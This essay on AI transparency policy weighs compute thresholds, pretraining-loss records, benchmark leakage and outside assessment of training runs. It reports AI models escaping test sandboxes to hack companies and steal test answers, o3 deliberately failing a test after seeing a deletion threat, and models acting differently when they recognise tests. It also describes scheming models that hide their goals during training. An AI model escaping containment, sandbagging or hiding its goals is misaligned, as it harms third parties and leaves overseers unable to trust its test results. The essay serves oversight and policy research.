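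Rules about outcomes also cannot replace laws that govern how developers build AI systems. Data protection law can require a company to have a lawful basis, such as consent, for using someone's personal data. Copyright holders may object to a company copying their books, whatever the model later writes. Labour law covers the people who label the data. Decisions under these laws depend on how the developer built the system. That premise is more open to dispute for rules that use training compute as a proxy for danger, or for worries about behaviour that arises in training.

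### What outsiders can work out

Even if a decision depends on techniques, a government may not need the developer's help. Analysts can estimate training compute from public clues. Researchers can change one ingredient of an open model at a time and measure the effect. And some outputs can be checked without knowing how the system works. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, gives the example of an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The solutions included proofs that anyone can download and verify by computer in minutes. Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, adds that checking is much less advanced in engineering, biotechnology and defence.

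Training data is much harder to check from outside. Shen and colleagues describe how extraction tests can err in both directions. A model can memorise a passage without producing it on request, so failing to extract a book doesn't prove that the developer left it out. Extracting a passage word for word doesn't prove that it was in the training data either, because a model can piece it together from fragments that appeared elsewhere.

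Outsiders also have to know what to look for. They can test whether a model seems to have seen a particular novel, but they cannot list everything the developer forgot or chose not to mention. Testing also cannot reveal facts that leave no trace in the model, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or whether the workers who labelled it received the pay the company reported.

It is similarly difficult to explain why one model is better than the last. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, lists some of the possible causes: better modelling methods, a larger training budget, better data, more post-training, changed prompts, added tools and updates to the live system. Researchers outside the company can't separate the effects of these causes. This matters to a government deciding whether to restrict chips, because the restriction will achieve less if most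 of the progress came from better data. Experiments on open models can show that a technique works, but not that OpenAI used it.

Taylor compares the problem to making computer chips. A manufacturer that measures a silicon wafer after every production step learns which step went wrong while there is still time to act, whereas a single test at the end shows only that the wafer failed. Taylor says frontier AI is still mostly tested at the end. This seriously limits a regulator who wants to tell a developer what to fix, though it matters less to one who only has to decide whether a model may be released. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

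Tests of the finished model may also become less informative, because models that recognise a test could give the answers evaluators expect. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, gave this warning in *Science* in June 2026, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up*. They propose adding tests that better resemble real use, so their warning supports better testing at least as much as access to training records.

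### Whether a company's word is enough

Outsiders who can't work out the facts could ask the companies. Companies have reasons to answer truthfully, since investors and customers can sue over false statements, employees can leak the truth, and a reputation for dishonesty is bad for business. Rivals can sue too, though they may not win. Shen and colleagues mention POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice seller that sued Coca-Cola over the labelling of one of its drinks. The US Supreme Court let the suit go ahead in 2014, but a jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016.

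In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed embarrassing incidents, which offers some support for the view that companies will tell the truth. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recount in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and reported that its models had hacked three other companies some months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly gave a test environment access to the internet. Meta also disclosed an incident.

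Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, draw the opposite lesson. They credit the companies for speaking up, but point out that the public cannot know what other companies, or the same ones, have left out. Aircraft makers do not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly, and public companies do not approve their own audits. Freedman and Hadfield want licensed outside organisations to judge whether AI companies' safety measures work.

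The computer security researcher Thorsten Holz made much the same case in *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, August 2026). Holz wrote that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify, and that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified the break-ins. The second claim is slightly too strong, because according to Taylor, Hugging Face had spotted and stopped the intrusion five days before OpenAI realised that its own tests were the cause. But Hugging Face could see only its own side of the event, and had to rely on OpenAI to explain what the models were doing.

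The Anthropic case is the most instructive because it doesn't involve dishonesty. Nobody noticed the break-ins when they happened. If Anthropic had said in June that it knew of no such incidents, it would have been sincere, even though the break-ins had already happened. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity can discourage lying, but an outside check can also catch mistakes.

These incidents are good evidence that governments need independent checks, but they have little to do with techniques. They concern what models did in tests and how well companies contained those models. An investigator would have needed activity logs and details of the test environment, but probably not the training recipe. Holz's examples of inaccessible information are results from tests of unreleased models and from containment experiments. His article therefore supports the premise about unchecked statements much more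 than the claim that policy depends on knowing how developers build their systems.

Food labels may be a better comparison for statements about techniques. Shen and colleagues report that the FDA took random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Labels on AI systems could well be less accurate, because nobody outside an AI company can measure its training data the way a laboratory can measure the vitamins in cereal. Liability may make them even less accurate, because the penalty for a vague list of training sources can be far smaller than the cost of the copyright suit that a complete list could bring.

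The strength of an unchecked statement as evidence depends on how likely the company would be to make it if it were false. Few companies would invent a break-in by their own models, so an admission of one is strong evidence. A claim that training data did not overlap with test questions can be much weaker evidence. Suppose companies make this claim in 95% of cases where it is true and 80% of cases where it is false. Someone who thought it 50% likely to be true before hearing the claim should then think it about 54% likely, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80). If the prospect of an audit reduced the 80% to 10%, the same claim would justify about 90% confidence.

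### Three meanings of "precondition"

People who call transparency about techniques a precondition for evidence-based AI policy could mean that it is necessary for all such policy, necessary for some decisions, or only helpful. The first claim needs much more support than the last.

Laws against sexual deepfakes show that not all policy needs knowledge of techniques. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A prosecutor has to show who appears in the image, that the person did not consent and that the defendant published it, but not how large the image generator is or how it was trained. Legislators could learn that the harm was real by listening to victims. They would need to know about techniques only for a different kind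 of rule, such as one requiring developers to keep images of child abuse out of their training data.

A harder case involves two models with the same test score, one of which trained on some of the questions. Suppose that each gets 80 out of 100 on a medical exam and a health service will buy only a model that can score at least 70 on new questions. Model A had seen none of the questions. Model B had memorised the answers to 60 of them and got half of the other 40 right. If *c* is the share of questions a model has memorised and *a* is its accuracy on the rest, its score is

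*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*, so *a* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

For Model B, *a* is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 50%. If the memorised questions were no easier or harder than the others, Model B would score about 50 on a new exam and Model A about 80. The health service should buy A and reject B, but it can't use the published scores to tell them apart.

The health service may not need to know about the training data, because it could instead write a new exam and keep it secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial of this approach by AVERI, an institute that studies how to verify AI systems. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused prompts from an established set of safety tests. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted prompts and the model's weights went into a secure enclave, a protected area of Google's hardware. This kept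 the prompts secret from Google and the weights secret from AVERI. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

New questions can solve the health service's problem without the developer revealing any techniques, but they have limits. They are expensive to write if each needs a specialist or a laboratory experiment. They can't correct old scores for models that are no longer available, which matters to anyone studying how fast AI has improved. A developer may also have trained a model on thousands of similar exam questions. The model could then do well on any new exam of that type and still be poor at advising patients. To detect this, the health service would have to see the training data or design a very different test.

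Some decisions do require knowledge of techniques. The argument is strongest where the law concerns the process itself, as with consent or licensing. Shen and colleagues take roughly this position, and add that the information has to fit the purpose. An author who wants to know whether a company used a particular book needs to be able to ask about that book, and gets little from a general summary of the data. For many other decisions, knowing the techniques would save time or make test results easier to interpret, but would not be essential. Horvitz and West are closest to this view. TechRadar reports that they don't think people need to understand every line of code or every parameter, and that they value partial understanding because it can help people catch risks early.

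### Seeing is not the same as governing

The argument assumes that someone who sees a system's techniques can do something useful with the information. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford questioned this in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), which sets out ten limits of transparency as a way to understand and govern algorithms. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* (Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea, 2023) summarises the central point, that the ideal of transparency equates seeing inside a system with understanding it. Developers do not always fully understand their own systems, and the systems change over time. Even people who understand a system may have no power to make its owner change it.

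This criticism applies especially to training data. A dataset of one trillion tokens contains roughly 750 billion words, which would take one person more than 5,000 years to read without a break. Publishing it would be of little use to anyone without software to search it and the expertise to interpret the results. Kemper and Kolkman conclude in *Transparent to whom* (2018) that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a "critical audience" of people able and willing to scrutinise it. Shen and colleagues suggest that journalists, academics and non-profit groups could do this on the public's behalf.

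Information can also do harm when its audience can't use it. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) warns that such information can give people a false sense of power and shift responsibility from companies to users. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) cites experiments in which people made no better decisions when the model they used was easy to interpret. Those experiments tested individual users, so they are weak evidence about what a well-staffed regulator would do with a developer's records. Bommasani and colleagues, who produce the Transparency Index, acknowledged in its 2024 edition that more information will not necessarily make the digital world fairer, and that companies can use transparency to distract from larger questions about their power.

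Ananny and Crawford's critique does not refute the argument for access to techniques, because access can be necessary without being sufficient. A tax inspector needs a company's accounts, but also training, time and the authority to impose a penalty. The critique does undermine proposals that stop at disclosure. Bates and colleagues found that more was needed when they tried to explain data systems at three British public bodies: the welfare department, the BBC and the National Health Service. Although two of the three were partners in the project, the researchers struggled with missing information, uncertainty and a lack of resources. Following Ananny and Crawford's suggestion, they treated these limits as "openings" for better practice, and proposed stronger legal rights to information, proper funding and a shared say in what organisations reveal.

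A further difficulty is that a frontier AI company may not understand its own techniques. Horvitz and West describe AI systems that design and refine other AI systems, so that performance improves while people lose track of how. They call this "operational opacity". An outside inspector could receive every training record and still find nobody at the company who can explain the system's choices. Horvitz and West propose that AI systems that contribute to their own development should also produce explanations that people can examine, but someone would still have to check whether those explanations are accurate.

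## Training compute as a test of the argument

Training compute is a good test of the argument because two major laws already depend on it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Developers whose models exceed either threshold have extra duties, such as publishing safety information. Yet none of the frontier developers in the latest Transparency Index disclosed how much compute they used for training.

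### What compute stands for

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that developers have built more capable models through increasingly large training runs, and that many capabilities, such as automated hacking, can serve attackers as well as defenders. Both proxies are imperfect, since a developer with good methods can get a capable model from a modest run, and some capable models do little harm.

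Compute has practical advantages that better measures of danger lack. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips, but it can't test the model until the model exists. A high compute threshold also exempts nearly every small company. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford.

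The two laws don't count the same operations, so one model can have a different compute total under each. The AI Act's preamble includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training data written by other models. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but does not mention synthetic data.

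### How outsiders estimate it

Analysts who lack a company's own figure have two ways to estimate it. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of training data:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of weights (also called parameters) and *D* is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, a model does about two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per weight for each token.

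Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 6 gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

The second method starts from the hardware:

*C* ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

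Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data. For example, 16,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 70 days at 40% utilisation, would do about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Analysts can look for clues to these inputs in company announcements, chip orders and the size of data centres. They also have to guess how many of its chips a company used for one training run, because it uses the same kind of chips for experiments and for serving customers.

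Now suppose that Meta had kept both inputs to the first formula secret, and that an analyst's guess at each could be off by a factor of three in either direction. The true figure could then be anywhere from 4 × 10²⁴, if both guesses were too high, to 3 × 10²⁶, if both were too low. That range extends from below the EU's threshold to above California's. Two errors won't usually both be that large and in the same direction, so it is fairer to treat them as independent. This narrows the range to between 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.8 × 10²⁶, which still includes both thresholds.

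An uncertainty of a factor of three is realistic. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and *N* counts only those active weights. In the comments on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has 10 trillion weights in total, based on the memory of the Google chips it might be designed to run on. The share that would be active also came up in the discussion. GPT-4 is thought to have used about one weight in eight, while the open-weight model Kimi K2 uses about one in 30. At those ratios, a model with 10 trillion weights would have either 1.25 trillion or about 330 billion active weights. The compute estimate therefore varies almost fourfold, even without counting uncertainty about the number of tokens.

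The first formula also leaves out much of what developers now do. Reinforcement learning takes about two operations per active weight for every token the model generates, plus the compute used by any model that grades the results, and the pretraining total includes none of those tokens. Synthetic data can matter even more. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under both thresholds. Generating those tokens with a larger model that has 2 trillion active weights would take another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The smaller model would exceed the EU's threshold only if regulators counted that compute, and an outsider could not tell from the model where its training data came from.

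### Anthropic's figure

On 4 December 2026, outsiders got a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong discussion.

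Vladimir Nesov, one of the people whose estimates were too high, explained in that discussion what had probably gone wrong. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active weights and that Anthropic had trained them on about 120 tokens per active weight, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the first formula. After Kaplan's statement, Nesov revised the guesses to about 450 billion active weights and 60 tokens per active weight, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nesov also halved the hardware estimate, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. These are still guesses, but after a single sentence from Anthropic, a careful outsider had lowered the compute estimate by a factor of four, from above California's threshold to below it.

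This strongly supports the premise that outsiders can't work out some techniques well enough, at least where a legal threshold is involved. It also shows that a company may need to reveal little. An upper limit on compute was enough to correct the main error, and Kaplan did not disclose any model's size or anything about its training data.

If models can advance the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, SB 53 will miss some of the frontier models it is meant to cover. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew this conclusion on the day of the statement. He said that relying on the threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, and that since June Anthropic had recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes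 it trains its models more efficiently than its rivals.

A company is more believable when it asks for rules that would cover more of its own models than when it asks for an exemption. Still, Anthropic also has much to gain from a reputation for efficiency. Kaplan said that "most" of the models stayed under 10²⁶, but didn't identify them or say how far under they were. Nesov pointed out that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. To decide which Claude models SB 53 covers, California would need each model's compute figure and the chip records behind it.

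The news also matters for proposed international agreements, since many of them would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. The LessWrong post raised the concern that if frontier models need less compute than people thought, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to build dangerous ones. Nesov replied that this depends on how much training compute it takes for dangerous capabilities to appear. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods have since made training about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP.

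### How a fixed threshold ages

As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models without crossing a fixed legal compute threshold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many benchmarks to put models on a single scale of capability, even models that had no benchmarks in common. They then compared how much compute developers had needed to reach the same level in different years, and estimated that training became about six times as efficient each year.

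At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year. After about 15 months, the compute required will fall below the EU's threshold as well. The table shows how much the result depends on the rate.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
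| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

The tenfold rate is within the range given in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, and perhaps tenfold or more. It adds that changing some assumptions could alter some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

The lowest rate comes from experiments by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for training a model and a public dataset, then trained models with different combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

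That is much slower than sixfold, but the two figures measure different things. Patel and Han left out post-training and could not include methods that companies keep secret. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, and some improvements matter more in larger runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM grows with scale. So 1.9-fold is probably too low for frontier models, but even that rate would make a fixed threshold out of date within a few years.

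Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on training compute, the undisclosed figure they are supposed to help with. An analyst can't calculate how efficiently a company trained a closed model without knowing how much compute it used. Nesov's first estimate of the compute for Claude Opus 4 would have made Anthropic's methods look about four times less efficient than the revised estimate does. And if most of the gains come from data, as Patel and Han found for pretraining, they come from the part of the process that companies disclose least about.

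Fixed thresholds also capture more models over time, because chips get cheaper and companies spend more. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators will have to deal with many models or keep raising the threshold.

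David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised a political version of this objection in October 2026 against a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. The bill would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

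Sacks and McCandlish want the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to cover models that can do a certain amount of damage should fall over time, because the same capability takes less compute each year. One meant to pick out the few most advanced developers should rise, or move with the largest training run so far. A fixed threshold can't serve both purposes for long. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, while California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to the legislature each year, starting in 2027. To choose new thresholds, officials will need better figures for compute and algorithmic progress than outsiders have now.

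### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Two weeks before Kaplan's statement, OpenAI had published a different measure of its progress, pretraining loss. This is the average of −log *p* that training reduces, measured here on text the model has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought the need for shared standards was more urgent.

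*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the losses of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses are natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and the later model 47%.

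METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the record to estimate how fast pretraining was improving (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the data, one before and one after February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate. This speed-up is the reverse of what standard scaling laws suggest, since each further reduction in loss normally takes more compute than the last. There are too few data points to fix the rate precisely, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

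The record gave outsiders new evidence about the pace of AI progress. While the largest developers kept their model sizes secret, people argued about whether pretraining had stopped improving. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the record as evidence from a closed laboratory that it was still improving. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little although the models came out almost three years apart. He inferred that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 had come from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. So people who suspected a plateau were partly right about OpenAI through the end of 2025 but wrong about 2026.

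Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence why the loss then fell so fast. OpenAI may have made a lasting improvement in its methods, perhaps with AI doing some of the research, or it may have been catching up. In a LessWrong discussion, gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The breakpoint in METR's graph roughly matches the arrival of the model OpenAI called Spud. If this is right, the recent rate is a poor guide to the next few years.

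Part of the change may also be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected this. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample was small, and some readers asked whether the company had corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Mowshowitz thought an artefact unlikely. But broad indices of capability did not speed up as much. METR suggested one reason in a short note on 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which the capability tests measure and pretraining loss does not.

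Knowing how much compute OpenAI used to train each of the 13 models would help to separate these explanations. If the later models used ten times as much as the earlier ones, much of the fall in loss would be the ordinary result of larger runs. If they used the same amount, OpenAI's methods must have improved a great deal. OpenAI published the losses without compute, model sizes or numbers of tokens, and the sample of code is private, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December but used different data, so readers can't compare the two companies' losses directly.

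The most informative number in this episode was a test result for models at a stage customers never see. OpenAI could publish it without revealing how it had trained them, which is one reason to ask companies for measurements first. But a government that wants to know whether the acceleration will continue needs to know what caused it, and that requires information about the techniques.

### Thresholds as a stopgap

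Compute thresholds remain defensible as a first filter. With them, a developer can know before training whether to expect extra duties, and thousands of companies don't have to prove that their models are harmless. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends that regulators update the thresholds and use other measures alongside them. The AI Act already does this in part. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above.

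Revenue is easier to check, because companies already have audited accounts. SB 53 uses it as a second filter, reserving its strictest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects small companies from the cost of compliance, but revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product would fall below the threshold.

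Measured capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, but it comes too late for a government to use it to decide who must take precautions during training. The government also has to choose the tests and make sure the results reflect the model's full capability. Capability may work better as a second stage, in which the government uses compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide which further duties apply.

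Pretraining loss falls between the two. It measures performance and developers can track it during training, but it omits the effects of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports a similar pattern for three versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. He favoured combining tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the development work AI does.

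A different approach is to measure all of a company's compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, including its purpose, the model involved and the number of chip-hours. Auditors would check the logs, and the public would see what share of compute went to research, customers and other uses. The logs would include experiments and synthetic data generation, which single-run thresholds miss. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would be too easy to cheat, but that with extra safeguards auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to deceive them. If they are right, this would be far more accurate than outside estimates that range over a factor of 20 or more. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has taken a small step towards such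 reporting by publishing how it allocates its compute.

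## Training history as a test of the argument

A government that wants to know how a model behaves can usually test the finished model. It needs the training history (the checkpoints, the data, the tasks and graders, and the changes the developer made along the way) only if those tests miss something. They can miss a lot if the test questions were in the model's training data, or if the model detects a test and behaves differently.

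### Leaked test questions

Benchmarks leak into training data when people post the questions online and crawlers copy them. MINT Research mentions two studies of the problem. Xu and colleagues examined 31 language models on mathematical reasoning and found substantial misuse of benchmark data. In January 2026, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found that scores rose with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model.

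Testing a model can leak the test questions. An evaluator who uses a company's interface has to send the questions in readable form and trust the company not to train on them. Receiving the weights would avoid this, but Andrew Trask and colleagues write in their technical report on AVERI's secure enclave trial that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights for this purpose. The enclave also had gaps, because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services certified that the enclave was running what both sides had approved. The model in the trial fitted on a single chip, unlike the largest models.

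A company can inflate a score by choosing which version to publish, even if no test questions leaked into the training data. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models take a test on which luck typically moves a score by one point, the top score will be about two points too high on average. A reader who sees only that score can't correct for this without knowing how many models were tested.

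Fixing these problems takes little knowledge of training techniques. Evaluators can write new questions, and developers can report how many variants they tested and how much the test overlaps with the training data, without revealing how they train their models.

### Models that recognise tests

New questions don't help if a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this can mislead people. A model may do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills, or behave better than usual in a test of its conduct. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, produced an example of the first when they gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test and planted a note that high-scoring models faced deletion. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted enough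 wrong ones to fail.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a "chain of thought" that evaluators can search for remarks about being tested. This method is becoming less reliable. O'Brien reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 could correctly identify tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model, but such remarks appeared in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

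A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited o3's chain of thought. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about tests, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. If o3 rarely suspects a test when it works for customers, the unedited test understated its covert misbehaviour by about half.

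A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

The researchers needed more than black-box access for these experiments, but they did not need to know what data or rewards had been used to train the models. Evaluation awareness is therefore a good argument for letting evaluators look inside a model (white-box access), but a weaker one for showing them how the developer built it.

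### The case for assessing training runs

In July 2026, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* extended the argument from finished models to training. Apollo's main worry is scheming, in which a model pursues a goal its developers didn't intend and deliberately hides it. Apollo reasons that a schemer can escape detection only if it chooses well when to act on that goal and people can't follow its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other circumstances.

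A half-trained model may fail at one or both. For example, it might write that it will give the grader the expected answer so that training doesn't change its goals. If the developer then trains it on examples with more innocent reasoning, the remark may disappear while the goal remains. The finished model would pass its tests, just as a model that had lost the goal would. Someone who had seen the earlier checkpoint would at least know to investigate.

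Apollo thinks scheming is likely easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen such a schemer emerge in the wild, so nobody knows how to test for one properly. Apollo has a stake in the proposal because it planned to carry out these assessments and later ran a pilot at OpenAI.

The proposal has three tiers of access. In the first, outside evaluators test checkpoints, either by sending the developer a fixed set of tests or by querying the checkpoints directly. Direct querying is better because evaluators can follow up on a strange answer. The main commercial risk is that a rival could use large amounts of a model's reasoning to train a copy. Apollo thinks a developer can contain this risk by keeping the testing on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves them.

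In the second tier, outsiders inspect the training data, including example answers, reinforcement learning tasks, graders and the model's recorded attempts. Checkpoint tests can show that a model behaves deceptively on the evaluator's tasks, but not whether it did so during training, when a high score would have reinforced the behaviour. The data may also show whether the problem came from a single faulty dataset, which is easy to replace, or from a slight pressure spread over hundreds of tasks, which is much harder to remove.

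Inspecting data also exposes more valuable secrets. An evaluator would find it hard to smuggle out a terabyte of text but can remember a training method that takes one sentence to explain. The usual protection is a confidentiality agreement. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data between two nearby checkpoints that behave very differently. The developer could also scan the data using the evaluator's instructions and return only the scores.

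In the third tier, outsiders review the developer's decisions. The developer logs each problem it noticed during training and how it responded, such as by fixing a grader, adding data or going back to an earlier checkpoint. Each change may be sensible, but a developer that keeps making changes until the worrying reasoning stops may end up selecting for models that don't write it down. Apollo admits that nobody knows how much of this is too much. It expects developers to find the log easier to share than the data.

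Developers already do some of this work. According to MINT Research, Anthropic checked training tasks and monitored reinforcement learning for Mythos Preview, but said it had "not quantified the effectiveness" of these checks and had found some faulty tasks only after training on them. Alex Mallen, a reader of the proposal, objected that dangerous goals may be somewhat more likely to arise while a model is in use than during training, and even a perfect training record wouldn't reveal goals that arose in use.

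The tiers differ in how much they support the claim that policy needs knowledge of techniques. Outsiders can test a checkpoint like any other model, so the first tier requires almost no knowledge of techniques. Only the second and third tiers show outsiders how the developer built the system.

### What the o3 checkpoints showed

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints from a training run for o3. The researchers, from Apollo and OpenAI, wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers intended or what it expected the grader to reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

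They used a language model to write thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts about a world in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents covered only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did the same tasks. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should make opposite choices.

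The researchers began with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. If *R*₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and the leadership doesn't, and *R*₂ is how often it does so when the preferences are swapped, the gap is

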